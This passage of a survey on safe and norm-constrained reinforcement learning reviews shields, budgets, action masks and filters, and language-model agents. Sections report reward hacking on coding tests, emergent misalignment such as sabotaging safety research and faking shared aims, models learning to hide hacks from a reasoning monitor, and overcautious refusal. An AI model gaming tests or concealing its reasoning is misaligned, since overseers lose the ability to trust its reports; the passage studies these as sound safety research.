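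SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five simulated tasks, where the environment differed from the one in which the trusted policy had trained. It did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended up earning about twice the trusted policy's reward, and they report that it met the safety constraint throughout.

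### Shields that loosen or tighten

A shield can also change as the agent learns, starting either strict or permissive. The default shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts strict. At first it has a list of the states each action can lead to, but no data on how likely each of those states is. Almost every action looks too risky, so the shield allows only those that look about as safe as the safest one. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, usually produces a very different shield. In three of the five environments, the agent's reward dropped for a while after updates.

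Updating the shield more often didn't reliably raise the reward. Near the gravity well, updates every 2,000 episodes gave a final reward of 12.9 and a crash risk of 8.2%. With updates every 250 episodes, the reward was −2.3 and the risk was zero, perhaps because the early shields had too little data and confined the agent. But in a task with sinkholes, frequent updates gave the higher reward.

How far ahead a shield looks can matter even more. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road, and its final policy had a 40% chance of an unsafe episode. With shields that looked at least 100 steps ahead, it took the safe road.

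*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) starts with a shield that allows every action. The agent explores grids with pits and slippery ground. After every 1,000 episodes, the system uses the recorded experience to build a simplified model that keeps only the type of terrain and any neighbouring pits. It uses this model to calculate each action's risk of leading to a fall within two steps, then blocks actions that are clearly riskier than the safest one.

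During training, the shield assumes that an action with unknown effects is harmless, so the agent can try it. After training, the final shield treats any action whose effects are still unknown as a violation.

Tappler and colleagues tested this in 24 grids (three layouts in eight sizes each), with 30 repetitions per grid. In one layout, where the route passes close to pits, the shield made almost no difference in the three smallest grids. In the fourth-smallest, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, half as many as unshielded agents needed. In the two largest, unshielded agents failed to reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. A second layout with walls gave similar results in its larger grids. In the third, where the pits were further from the best route, the shield had little effect.

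The drawback is that the agents had to fall into pits before the shield could learn to block anything, and early in training they did so consistently. Tappler and colleagues accept that their method therefore can't enforce absolute safety.

### Three ways around the same obstacle

All these agents need to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. Liaw and Plaut group the ways to do this into prior knowledge of what is safe, a fallback action that is always safe, and help from a mentor. CoLSAFE-MDP relies on its initial safe states and the limit L, and SOOPER relies on its trusted policy. Tappler and colleagues' agents start with none of these, so they learn which actions to avoid by falling.

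Liaw and Plaut also show that a fallback isn't always enough. If losses can be unboundedly large, an agent that always acts in its first round can have an infinite expected loss. And if every situation an agent meets is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero.

Their own algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around familiar situations. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, about 7 for 1,000 rounds and 14 for a million, so the algorithm can explore somewhat farther in a longer run. This works only if similar situations have similar outcomes and a few features are enough to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, the main term in their bound on total losses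 is about 10,000 with one feature, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 features it is about 870,000, nearly one unit per round.

### When one word changes the verdict

Norms expressed in language fit these assumptions badly. "Take the lamp you bought" and "take the lamp she bought" differ by one word, yet only the second is likely to be theft. Suppose a language model places the two sentences 0.1 apart, and their acceptability scores are 1 and −1. The limit L then has to be at least 20. With L = 20, even a noise-free score of 1 for one sentence shows only that sentences within 0.05 of it are acceptable. The permitted set can't grow to include the nearest neighbour, so the agent has to check almost every command separately.

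A designer could use a different distance measure that places the two sentences far apart, such as one taken from inside a norm model. But such a measure is reliable only where the norm model already distinguishes right from wrong, so the guarantee would depend on the judgement it was supposed to check.

The agent also has nothing to measure at the edge of the permitted set. A rover can measure a slope, but an agent can't tell from taking a lamp whether it was wrong to take it.

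Budgets don't require similar commands to be equally acceptable, so they transfer to norms more easily. The designer still has to decide which violations can share a budget. If every violation counts the same, a budget that allows one trespass also allows one murder, so serious violations must count for much more or have separate limits. A trusted policy also transfers in part, since an agent can often decline to act, but declining isn't a safe fallback when the norm requires action, such as keeping a promise or helping someone in danger.

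### Norms that depend on what happened before

Some norms can't be expressed as a fixed set of permitted actions, even with perfect labels. Apologising may be required only after an insult, and a promise changes what the agent may do later. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, handle such norms with *normative restraining bolts*. Each norm has a small automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as events occur. For a promise, it might move from "nothing promised" to "promise open", then to "violation" if the agent breaks the promise. The agent receives each automaton's current state along with its ordinary observations, and receives a penalty whenever an automaton reaches "violation". The automaton then resets so it can detect another breach.

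The method penalises breaches but doesn't reward compliance. Rewarding compliance would also reward the agent when the norm didn't apply, and the agent could collect more reward by prolonging the game.

The tests of the method used Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and can earn 200 extra points for eating a frightened ghost. One norm forbids eating ghosts, and a conflicting norm requires the player to eat one before reaching 100 points. A repair norm requires the player to give up a turn after eating a ghost. The table shows averages per game for one learning algorithm, PPO.

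| Norms | Games with deadline missed | Ghosts eaten | Repairs skipped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3.64 | 3.39 | 1,498 |
| No ghosts | – | 0.005 | – | 839 |
| No ghosts, but one before 100 points | 3.6% | 1.03 | – | 909 |
| The same, with repair | 3.3% | 1.10 | 0.003 | 1,030 |

Under the conflicting norms, the agents usually ate one ghost to meet the deadline and then stopped, which is the smallest violation that resolves the conflict. They also almost always made the repair. But the outcome depended heavily on the learning algorithm. DQN agents, which learn Q-values, missed the deadline in 41% of games under the two conflicting norms and won only 18%.

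Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties by trying 100 combinations for each set of norms and scoring the resulting behaviour. They had previously ranked norms strictly, so that no improvement on a lower norm could justify any loss on a higher one. A strict ranking fails when some risk is unavoidable. If avoiding collisions has absolute priority, a self-driving car will stay in the garage, because every trip carries a small risk. The agent described earlier, which always minimises expected violations before considering reward, would do the same. The new scoring gives compliance with each norm ten times the weight of compliance with the next one down, so a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a tiny loss on a higher one.

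The agents still learned these norms by breaking them, over millions of training steps. The game also reported every relevant event correctly. In a text game, a norm model or some other classifier would have to recognise the events, and a single mistake could have lasting effects. If the classifier missed the agent's promise to give a friend its ticket, the automaton would stay in the "nothing promised" state, and the agent would receive no penalty for giving the ticket to someone else.

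## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far started with no knowledge of their world. Developers first train a large language model to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*, and that text includes accounts of trespassing, burglary and angry householders. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a policy that already writes sensible commands. At the stranger's gate, such an agent can guess what lies in the garden and why it shouldn't go in. Blocking it there should leave a smaller gap in its knowledge than the same block leaves in an agent that learns only from its own steps.

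Even a model that has learned a norm may break it if its reasoning starts badly. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) sent 313 harmful requests to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe. Four of the models answered safely 58% of the time on average. When they had to continue from the first 200 words of a smaller, less safe model's reasoning, the average fell to 37%. The rate for a more careful model from another family fell from 95% to 77%.

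### Reinforcement works on what the model already does

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how one training step changes the average level of a trait. A trait can be any measurable property of an output, such as agreeing with the user or committing a theft. If the property depends only on the prompt and the output, the formula is

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

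Here s is an output's trait score, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when the update makes outputs with the trait more probable relative to the others. The covariance is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population.

Suppose an agent steals in 25% of its attempts at a game. Attempts with a theft succeed more often, so an update makes each of them 1.4 times as likely. Thefts then occur in 0.25 × 1.4 = 35% of attempts, although theft itself is neither rewarded nor penalized. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. If the agent never steals, the share stays at zero, and a penalty for theft would never apply.

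Soubki and colleagues checked the formula on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality that was only correlated with the trait. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, but a trait that no action displays "cannot increase or decrease". They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions in which a user suggested an answer, rewarding it only for correctness. The formula's estimates closely matched the measured change in how strongly wrong suggestions swayed the model.

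Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

A language model gives almost any text some probability, so a trait's true level is rarely exactly zero, but a rare behaviour may still never appear in training. Each run in the arithmetic experiment drew 12,800 responses, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per response would appear in about 1.3% of such runs.

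Outputs that never appear can still become more likely, because the model's parameters are shared and ω reflects every change in probability, whatever caused it. In a pretrained model, the shared parameters also link behaviours that are associated in its training text.

### A mask written into the prompt

If a useful action is too rare to appear, a designer can change what the model samples. Rare actions are especially a problem for GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all choose the same chess move.

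*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses *verbalised action masking*. The prompt contains a chess position, all the legal moves and a list of allowed moves, and the model must answer with a move from the allowed list. Any other answer receives a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. Despite its name, the method is an instruction combined with a reward penalty. It does not set the probability of other moves to zero, as a true action mask would, so the model can still choose them.

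During training, the program uses the list to force variety. The model answers eight times for each position. If none of the answers is the move that the chess engine Stockfish rates best, the program removes every allowed move the model has tried from the list and asks for eight more answers. This continues for up to four rounds, and GRPO treats each round as a separate group.

Suppose a model gives three moves a probability of 30% each and the best move 1%. Sixteen ordinary attempts have about a 15% chance of including the best move. If the first eight attempts include all three likely moves, those moves are then removed, and the remaining moves keep their relative probabilities, the best move's probability rises to 10% for the next eight attempts. The chance of trying it at least once in the two rounds is then about 60%. A real model might respond differently to the shorter list.

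Zhang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on 100,000 positions. The models rarely found good moves at the outset. When the researchers sampled answers to build a dataset for comparison, the smaller model found the listed solution in 5.7% of attempts and the larger one in 8.9%.

On 10,000 new puzzles, both models did better when trained with the shrinking list than with ordinary GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with the list also beat the 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO. In full games against a weak version of Stockfish, both models again made better moves when trained with the list.

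Models trained on the fixed collection of positions were better at puzzles, while those trained on positions from games against the engine were better at full games. A model that plays its own games trains on the kinds of position its policy leads to, which it will also face in its next game.

A norm mask removes actions because they violate a norm, whereas this method removes them because the model has already tried them. The two could be combined by removing commands from a permitted list as the agent tries them, until it has tried the less obvious ones. That might reveal a peaceful route the agent would otherwise miss. But chess has a complete list of legal moves and an engine that can score each of them. Zhang and colleagues note that other domains would need generated candidates and approximate scores, and for norms both could be wrong.

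### Practising recovery from a bad start

Shrinking the list changes which actions the model tries from a given position, whereas RECAP, a training method from Peng and colleagues, changes where the model starts. It puts the opening of a flawed chain of thought into the model's own reasoning. This opening comes from a model that reasons unsafely when the request is harmful, and from a model that tends to refuse everything when the request is harmless.

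The model continues from the inserted opening, and the reward depends on its final answer. To earn a high reward, it has to abandon the line of thought it was given. The update skips the inserted words, so it doesn't reward the model for writing such an opening itself.

This gives the model experience of states it might rarely reach on its own, much as the Jiminy Cricket agents saw later scenes by starting partway through a game. A masked agent lacks this kind of experience because it never has to work out what to do after a mistake.

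Peng and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. They compared RECAP with the same kind of reinforcement learning without the flawed openings.

| Test | Average gain from RECAP |
|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests (safety) | 12.3% |
| Requests that disguise a harmful aim (safety) | 21.0% |
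| Harmless requests (helpfulness) | 7.8% |

The gains also appeared when nobody inserted any reasoning during the test, and the models stayed as good at mathematics.

RECAP includes overcautious openings because a model can satisfy a safety objective by refusing everything. In the same comparison, methods that used only safety data made models safer but less helpful with harmless requests. Similarly, Li and Shi's agents stopped completing tasks when they trained on a penalty alone. RECAP rewards the model less for refusing when refusal is wrong, and gives it practice at recovering from overcautious openings. The share of prompts with flawed openings and the length of those openings both affect the balance between safety and refusal.

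Designers can easily insert flawed reasoning into an agent's training because a thought by itself harms nobody. But to practise recovering from a theft, an agent would have to start out already holding the stolen key, which requires a simulator or a game that the designer can reset.

### Rewarding moral choices directly

A designer can also add a moral term to the reward, and its form affects what the model learns. Suppose two players in a repeated game each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing.

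One moral reward subtracts 3 points for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the last round. Another replaces the player's own points with the two players' total. The table shows the reward for one round if the partner repeats its last move.

| Partner's move | Agent's choice | Own points | With the penalty | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 4 | 1 | 4 |
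| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both moral rewards favour cooperating with a cooperative partner. Against a partner who always defects, the penalty lets the agent defect too, while the joint reward trains it to keep cooperating even though this lowers its own payoff.

### When training rewards a violation

The software that runs such a game records every betrayal correctly. The reward is less reliable in coding tasks, because automatic tests stand in for a judgement of whether the program works. A model may learn to pass by ending the program before the tests run. If the training process doesn't detect this *reward hacking*, it rewards the model for cheating. The effect is the same when a norm model fails to flag a violation.

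In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned such cheating in coding environments also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable.

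Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 coding problems, made some of the tests wrong so that an honest solution would fail, and included hints in the prompt about ways to cheat. They trained the model five times in each condition and scored its misalignment on ten measures. In one scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules.

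Misalignment rose as the models began to hack. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to. Jose and Stastny also tested two of the remedies:

- **Preventing the hacking.** They closed the loopholes in the environment. The models didn't learn to hack and were less misaligned than the hackers.
- **Inoculation prompting.** They added an instruction such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to hack, but were about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never learned it.

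Closing the loopholes works like a correct mask, since the agent can no longer commit the violation. Inoculation prompting leaves the violation possible but changes how the prompt describes it, so two models can practise the same cheating and learn different things from it. The agents with a table of Q-values learned only from the states, actions and rewards.

Jose and Stastny think pretraining explains this, presumably because it links reward hacking with other kinds of misconduct. Strengthening reward hacking then strengthens the others, even if the model never produces them during training. The prompt seems to prevent this by presenting the cheating as innocent.

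The researchers tried to change what reward hacking meant to the model before it learned to hack. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably and defended this view in debates. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents. Its overall misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models that learned to hack without the documents.

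The method did work for a link that pretraining hadn't already made. After the model read documents that associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, learning to hack also made it reason that way more. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one. A developer who only asked the model for its opinion of reward hacking would have concluded that the documents had worked in both cases.

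The evidence for emergent misalignment from reward hacking is mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another reproduction with open models, where hacking appeared consistently but misalignment varied between models and runs. Jose and Stastny, whose own results come from one model and one environment, note that this reproduction found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting can also speed up hacking.

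The result is a reason not to ignore norm violations that earn a reward. An agent that learns to steal lanterns because a game rewards theft might become less honest elsewhere. A prompt explaining that theft is part of the game might prevent this, but the coding experiments didn't test either possibility.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Penalising reward hacking requires detecting it, and a reasoning model often mentions its plan to cheat before carrying it out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run at Google in which some of the training pressure fell directly on this written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model.

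During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this direct pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline in mentions.

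If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, the number of hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was hacking more often.

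A made-up example shows how a penalty on written reasoning can do this. A model can solve problems honestly, cheat openly or cheat silently. Honest attempts earn 0.4 on average because many fail. Cheating always earns 1, minus a penalty of 0.8 if the model mentions it in its reasoning. Each update multiplies the probability of each behaviour by e^(0.1 × reward), then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1.

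| | Honest | Cheats openly | Cheats silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| After 20 updates | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| After 50 updates | 39% | 9% | 52% |

After 20 updates, total cheating has fallen slightly, from 40% to 38%, so the penalty appears to work. By 50 updates, total cheating has reached 61%, almost all of it silent. It would have fallen to 20% by then if the penalty had also caught silent cheating. The outcome also depends on the 4% of attempts that were silent cheating at the start, because without them the updates would have had none to strengthen.

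The same problem could arise if a norm model scored an agent's reasoning as well as its commands. An agent that learned to write "I'll see what's in the garden" instead of "I'll rob the stranger" would lose fewer points for the same robbery. People could also no longer use its reasoning to discover thefts that the norm model missed.

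## Norm constraints in training, at deployment, or in both

A designer with a norm model still has to decide whether to apply it while the agent is learning, after it has finished learning, in both periods or in neither. The table compares these arrangements for an agent that learns in one stranger's garden and later works near others. Applying the norm only in training has two rows because the agent learns different things from a mask than from a penalty.

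| Norm applied | What the agent experiences in training | What it learns | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | The whole garden and the treasure | Robbery pays | Strangers in both periods |
| Training only, as a mask | Only what the permitted actions lead to | What permitted actions earn; forbidden ones keep their guessed values | Strangers after deployment, if the guesses favour robbery |
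| Training only, as a penalty | Robberies and their penalties, until robbery stops paying | Robbery costs more than it earns | Strangers during training, and later ones if the lesson doesn't carry over |
| Deployment only | The whole garden and the treasure | Robbery pays, and little about the alternatives | Strangers during training, and later ones when the filter misses a violation |
| Both, as a mask | Only what the permitted actions lead to | How to do well while the filter is on | Strangers in either period, when the filter misses a violation |

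If an agent trains in a simulator, it harms no real people while it learns. Penalties and filters added only at deployment then look much better, because their main drawback is the harm the agent does during training. In the real world, an agent that learns from penalties has to harm real people in order to learn. An agent that keeps learning after its release is also training in the real world. For language models, even simulated violations may be harmful, since some models that learned to cheat on coding tests also behaved worse elsewhere.

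### All four arrangements on one drone

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested all four arrangements on a small simulated drone. The drone has to follow a figure-eight, but the permitted area is 5% smaller than the figure, so the best flight breaks the rules, as does the best run through the treasure game. The filter predicts where each command would lead and makes the smallest correction that keeps the drone within its limits. Agents that trained with the filter also lost reward for each correction and started every episode from a safe state. The highest possible return was 250.

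| Training | Return with filter off | Return with filter on | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 222 | 200 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 222 | 210 | 67% |
| Filter, light penalty for corrections | 31 | 214 | 0.2% |
| Filter, penalty ten times as heavy | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |

With the filter on, no agent broke a limit during the tests. With it off, all of them did.

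Agents trained without a filter or a penalty lost 22 points when the filter came on. They had learned a path the filter didn't allow, and such agents tend to keep pushing against it, which makes the flight jerky. Agents trained with the filter did somewhat better under it, but the returns with the filter on lie within about one standard deviation of each other. The drop from 214 to 31 with the filter off is much clearer evidence. Agents trained with only a light penalty for corrections had come to depend on the filter. With the heavier penalty, agents lost nothing on average, although their returns without the filter still varied widely.

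The researchers also trained agents in a simulator and flew them on a real drone with the filter on. Agents trained with the filter earned up to 316 out of a possible 375, and agents trained with neither filter nor penalty earned 264. Agents trained with a penalty of 1 for violations but no filter earned 312, so the penalty alone brought most of the benefit.

### What a perfect filter costs

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that keeping the same filter on in training and at deployment need not lower performance. Its *perfect* filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the set of states from which it can stay safe forever. This filter leaves safe policies unchanged and makes any other policy safe, so the best policy with the filter on earns exactly as much reward as the best safe policy. An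 algorithm that normally converges to the best policy also converges with the filter on, without any safety violations while it learns.

In two simulated driving tasks with five runs each, a filter that simulated the consequences of each action prevented every violation, and the agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of agents without a filter. A learned filter allowed some violations, but fewer than the two methods without a filter did.

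The proof compares the agent with the best *safe* policy, which may be a poor one. If the norm forbids opening the stranger's gate and the agent can otherwise only walk away, the best safe return is 0, and the theorem still holds. If the filter wrongly blocks a permitted action, such as ringing the bell, the theorem's main condition fails. The proof also assumes that the filter and the environment never change.

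*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to contests. Two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the robot to play with that filter on. In simulation, the robot beat others trained with eight other safety methods. Wu and colleagues stress that the same filter must stay on at deployment. Their guarantee also requires perfect filters and an opponent that plays safely.

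### Norms in training against a filter added later

These experiments concern physical safety. For social norms, the closest comparison comes from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that Pan, Chan and colleagues published in 2023. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, with annotations for points, thirteen kinds of ethical violation, harm to other characters' well-being, and gains in power such as money or social influence. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that a given choice in a given scene always leads to the same next scene, so the next scene's annotations serve as labels for the choice.

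Pan and colleagues also trained an agent with policy shaping, using a language model to score each choice for immorality, harm and power-seeking.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* compares this method with a filter added to an agent after training, using ten of the games. The filter mixes a classifier's choice probabilities with the agent's, and a weight of 0.5 counts the two equally. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violation scores are scaled so that a random agent scores 100.

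| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |
| Plain | 29.67 | 162 |
| Norms in training | 27.65 | 106 |
| Filter added later, weight 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Filter added later, weight 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Norms in training and filter, weight 0.2 | 18.3 | 104 |
| Norms in training and filter, weight 0.6 | 14.8 | 99.5 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 |

The half-weight filter led to slightly fewer violations than training with norms, but the filtered agent kept 53% of the plain agent's points, while the agent trained with norms kept 93%. At a filter weight of 0.2, the filtered agent matched the norm-trained agent's violation score but still lost about 8 points more.

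A plausible reason is that an agent trained under a norm can look for routes that comply with it, whereas a filter added only at deployment pushes the agent off the only route it has learned. At a weight of 0.2, the chance that ten choices in a row all come from the agent's own policy is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. After a single choice from outside that policy, the agent may be in a part of the game it rarely saw in training.

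The totals understate the filter's effect because each filtered agent avoided only one kind of violation, while the table counts violations of every kind and averages over these agents. For all ten kinds, the half-weight filter scored lower, and so better, than training with norms when only the targeted violation was counted. For deception, the score was 79 with the filter and 98 with norms in training.

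It is also unclear how well the trained agent shows the effect of applying norms only in training. If the penalty was still active during the tests, the agent was constrained in both training and testing. Policy shaping doesn't directly change the stored Q-values, so if the penalty was inactive, the agent's restraint must have come from what it did and didn't experience while learning.

Adding the new filter to the agent trained with norms helped little. At weights of 0.4 and above, the results were almost the same as for the filtered plain agent. This doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues, because the agent had trained with a different norm model from the filter's.

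### Steering agents towards violations

Another experiment in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* casts doubt on how much of the improvement came from the norms. The researchers reversed the classifiers to steer agents *towards* violations, which should have raised their violation scores. At a weight of 0.2, the plain agent's score instead fell from 162 to 108, almost as much as when it was steered away from violations. Its points also fell by about the same amount in both cases. Most of the drop in violations therefore came from mixing in other choices, with steering in either direction.

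A few games may have dominated the plain agent's average, since its violation scores varied enormously between games. The researchers mention that loops between scenes can make a playthrough longer. Mixing in other choices could break such loops, which would reduce both points and violations. Training with norms may also have kept agents out of loops, which could explain part of their improvement.

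The direction of steering still mattered. At a weight of 0.6, the plain agent's total was 99 when steered away from violations and 110 when steered towards them. The gap was much larger for the kind of violation each classifier targeted. For deception, the figures were 78 and 137 respectively.

The researchers also used the reversed classifiers on the agent trained with norms, which largely undid its restraint for some kinds of violation. At a weight of 0.8, its score for killing rose from 102 to 163, about the same as the plain agent's 162. Deception rose from 98 to 162, above the plain agent's 142. Trespassing rose only from 102 to 116, far below the plain agent's 197, and unfair treatment of others fell.

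A classifier with a weight of 0.8 determines most of the agent's choices, so this is a weak test of how firmly the agent had learned restraint. At a weight of 0.2, killing didn't increase. But the result means that norms in training offer little protection against someone who controls the deployed system.

### The best case for each position

Hendrycks and colleagues make the moral argument for applying norms from the first step, which is that no agent should have to learn by trial and error that murder is bad. The argument is strongest when training takes place in the real world, and a reward penalty doesn't meet that standard. They also warn that agents trained on many games may absorb whatever those games reward, which is a reason to apply norms in simulators too.

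Könighofer and colleagues argue for using a shield at execution, however the agent was trained. In their deep-learning Snake experiment, a shield during play made agents with different training almost equally successful. But in an earlier test with simpler agents, also shielded during play, the agent trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games and the one trained without it won 54. A shield at execution can therefore make any agent safer, but a weak agent may still need to train with it to play well.

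Exact rules are sometimes available in training but not at deployment, as when a robot moves from a simulator to real hardware. For such cases, Zabounidis and colleagues suggest training with exact masks and deploying a learned predictor of them. Their best predictor preserved most of the agent's return in Craftax. People can also inspect the predictor and correct its mistakes, which is harder when the knowledge is spread through the whole policy. Zabounidis and colleagues report 99% accuracy, but with 43 actions that still means about one wrong label every two or three steps, so it was essential to train the predictor to avoid the errors that matter most.

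Ammanabrolu and colleagues choose the candidate actions before the agent starts learning. This approach suits a norm model that is slow to run, and with it their agent GALAD got the best results of any agent without an oracle. The generator that proposes GALAD's commands stays in place after training, so it constrains the agent both in training and at deployment.

There is also a case for applying norms only in training. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) object that shielding "leaves the safety in the machinery rather than the agent". They trained agents in Craftax with penalties, then tested them with a detector that counted violations but never intervened. In one task, killing a cow is an easy way to get food but counts as a violation, and the agent can grow plants instead.

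A limit on average violations still allows an occasional very bad episode, so Singh and colleagues prefer an objective that applies the limit to each episode. Once an episode exceeds its limit, further game reward no longer counts. When one violation was allowed per episode, agents trained this way averaged 1.04 violations in their worst tenth of episodes, compared with 1.14 for agents with an adjustable penalty and 2.20 for agents with a fixed weight on violations. All three had similar returns. An agent can therefore learn to limit violations fairly consistently without a filter, at least in the game it was trained on.

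### When deployment differs from training

Most of the evidence in favour of norms in training comes from agents tested where they had trained, including the Craftax agents and the MACHIAVELLI agents, each of which had its own game. Learned restraint may not carry over to new settings. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps its violations within a limit against its training opponents may exceed that limit against a new one. Similarly, an agent that learned not to steal from gardens might fail to recognise theft in a shop.

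A separate filter can work in a new environment even when the agent's own knowledge doesn't transfer. The MACHIAVELLI classifiers learned from other games and detected about 90% of violations in the test games, though with many false positives. GALAD's generator also learned from other games, but the agent had to learn each new game from scratch. For a shield like the one in Snake, the designer needs a model of how the new environment works, and a wrong model could block safe actions or allow dangerous ones.

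Replacing exact masks with predicted ones also creates a mismatch, which lowered the return of Zabounidis and colleagues' best agent. They suggest training a second policy that acts only under predicted masks. They also expect the predictor to get worse if its training labels are noisy, as labels from a norm model would be.

### When norms change after training

A designer can edit an external filter without retraining the agent. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes such a filter, called a "normative supervisor". It translates the norms and the current facts into a logical theory whose rules allow exceptions. A theorem prover determines which actions comply, and the supervisor removes the rest. If the designer adds a rule against entering gardens at night, the agent has to obey it from the next step.

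*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* notes that an agent with a supervisor depends on it to choose lawful actions. Reasoning about norms at every step can also be slow. One proposed design skips this reasoning when nothing relevant to the norms is happening, but it is unclear how the system would detect that without doing the reasoning.

Learned restraint, learned mask predictors and GALAD's generator all need retraining when the norms change, and sometimes when an agent moves to another culture. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that their norm model's data and the games' annotations lean heavily towards Western norms.

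Editing the filter changes what the agent may do without changing what it has learned. Suppose the stranger decides that visitors may enter the garden and take what they find. An agent trained under the old mask has never been inside and has to start learning there, while an agent trained without norms in a simulator has already learned the way to the treasure. If the norms become stricter instead, the agent with wider experience is also more likely to have learned another permitted route, provided it explored enough to find one. Broad training in a simulator, followed by an editable filter, is therefore better suited to norms that change often.

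### When the filter fails

An agent can do worst without a filter because it trained with one, as happened with the drone that earned 31 points without its filter. Penalising corrections during training made both the drone and the simulated spacecraft less dependent on their filters, but didn't close the gap in Snake.

Filters can also fail by responding too late. Könighofer and colleagues' shield looks ahead while the snake is moving along a corridor. In their tests, looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but looking close to 30 steps ahead took more than ten seconds on average. If the agent reaches a crossing before the calculation ends, it needs a harmless action to take until then, such as waiting.

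Combining penalties in training with a filter at deployment helps most when the two fail in different situations. Suppose a trained agent attempts a theft at 5% of its opportunities and the filter misses 10% of attempts. If these failures are independent, the agent steals at only 0.5% of opportunities. But if the same norm model supplied the penalties and runs the filter, the agent has learned which thefts the model misses. An agent that pockets apples because the model only flags "steal" will keep pocketing them, and the filter may catch none of its attempts, leaving the theft rate at 5%.

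The two reasons for using norms in both training and deployment therefore conflict. Agents perform best with the filter they trained with, but a different norm model at deployment is more likely to catch what the first one missed. One compromise, which none of these experiments tried, is to keep the training filter and add a second one that intervenes only in serious cases.

### Which arrangement suits which conditions

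| Condition | Arrangement favoured | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Violations during training would hurt real people | Both, with a mask or shield from the first step | Argument for social norms; experiment for physical limits |
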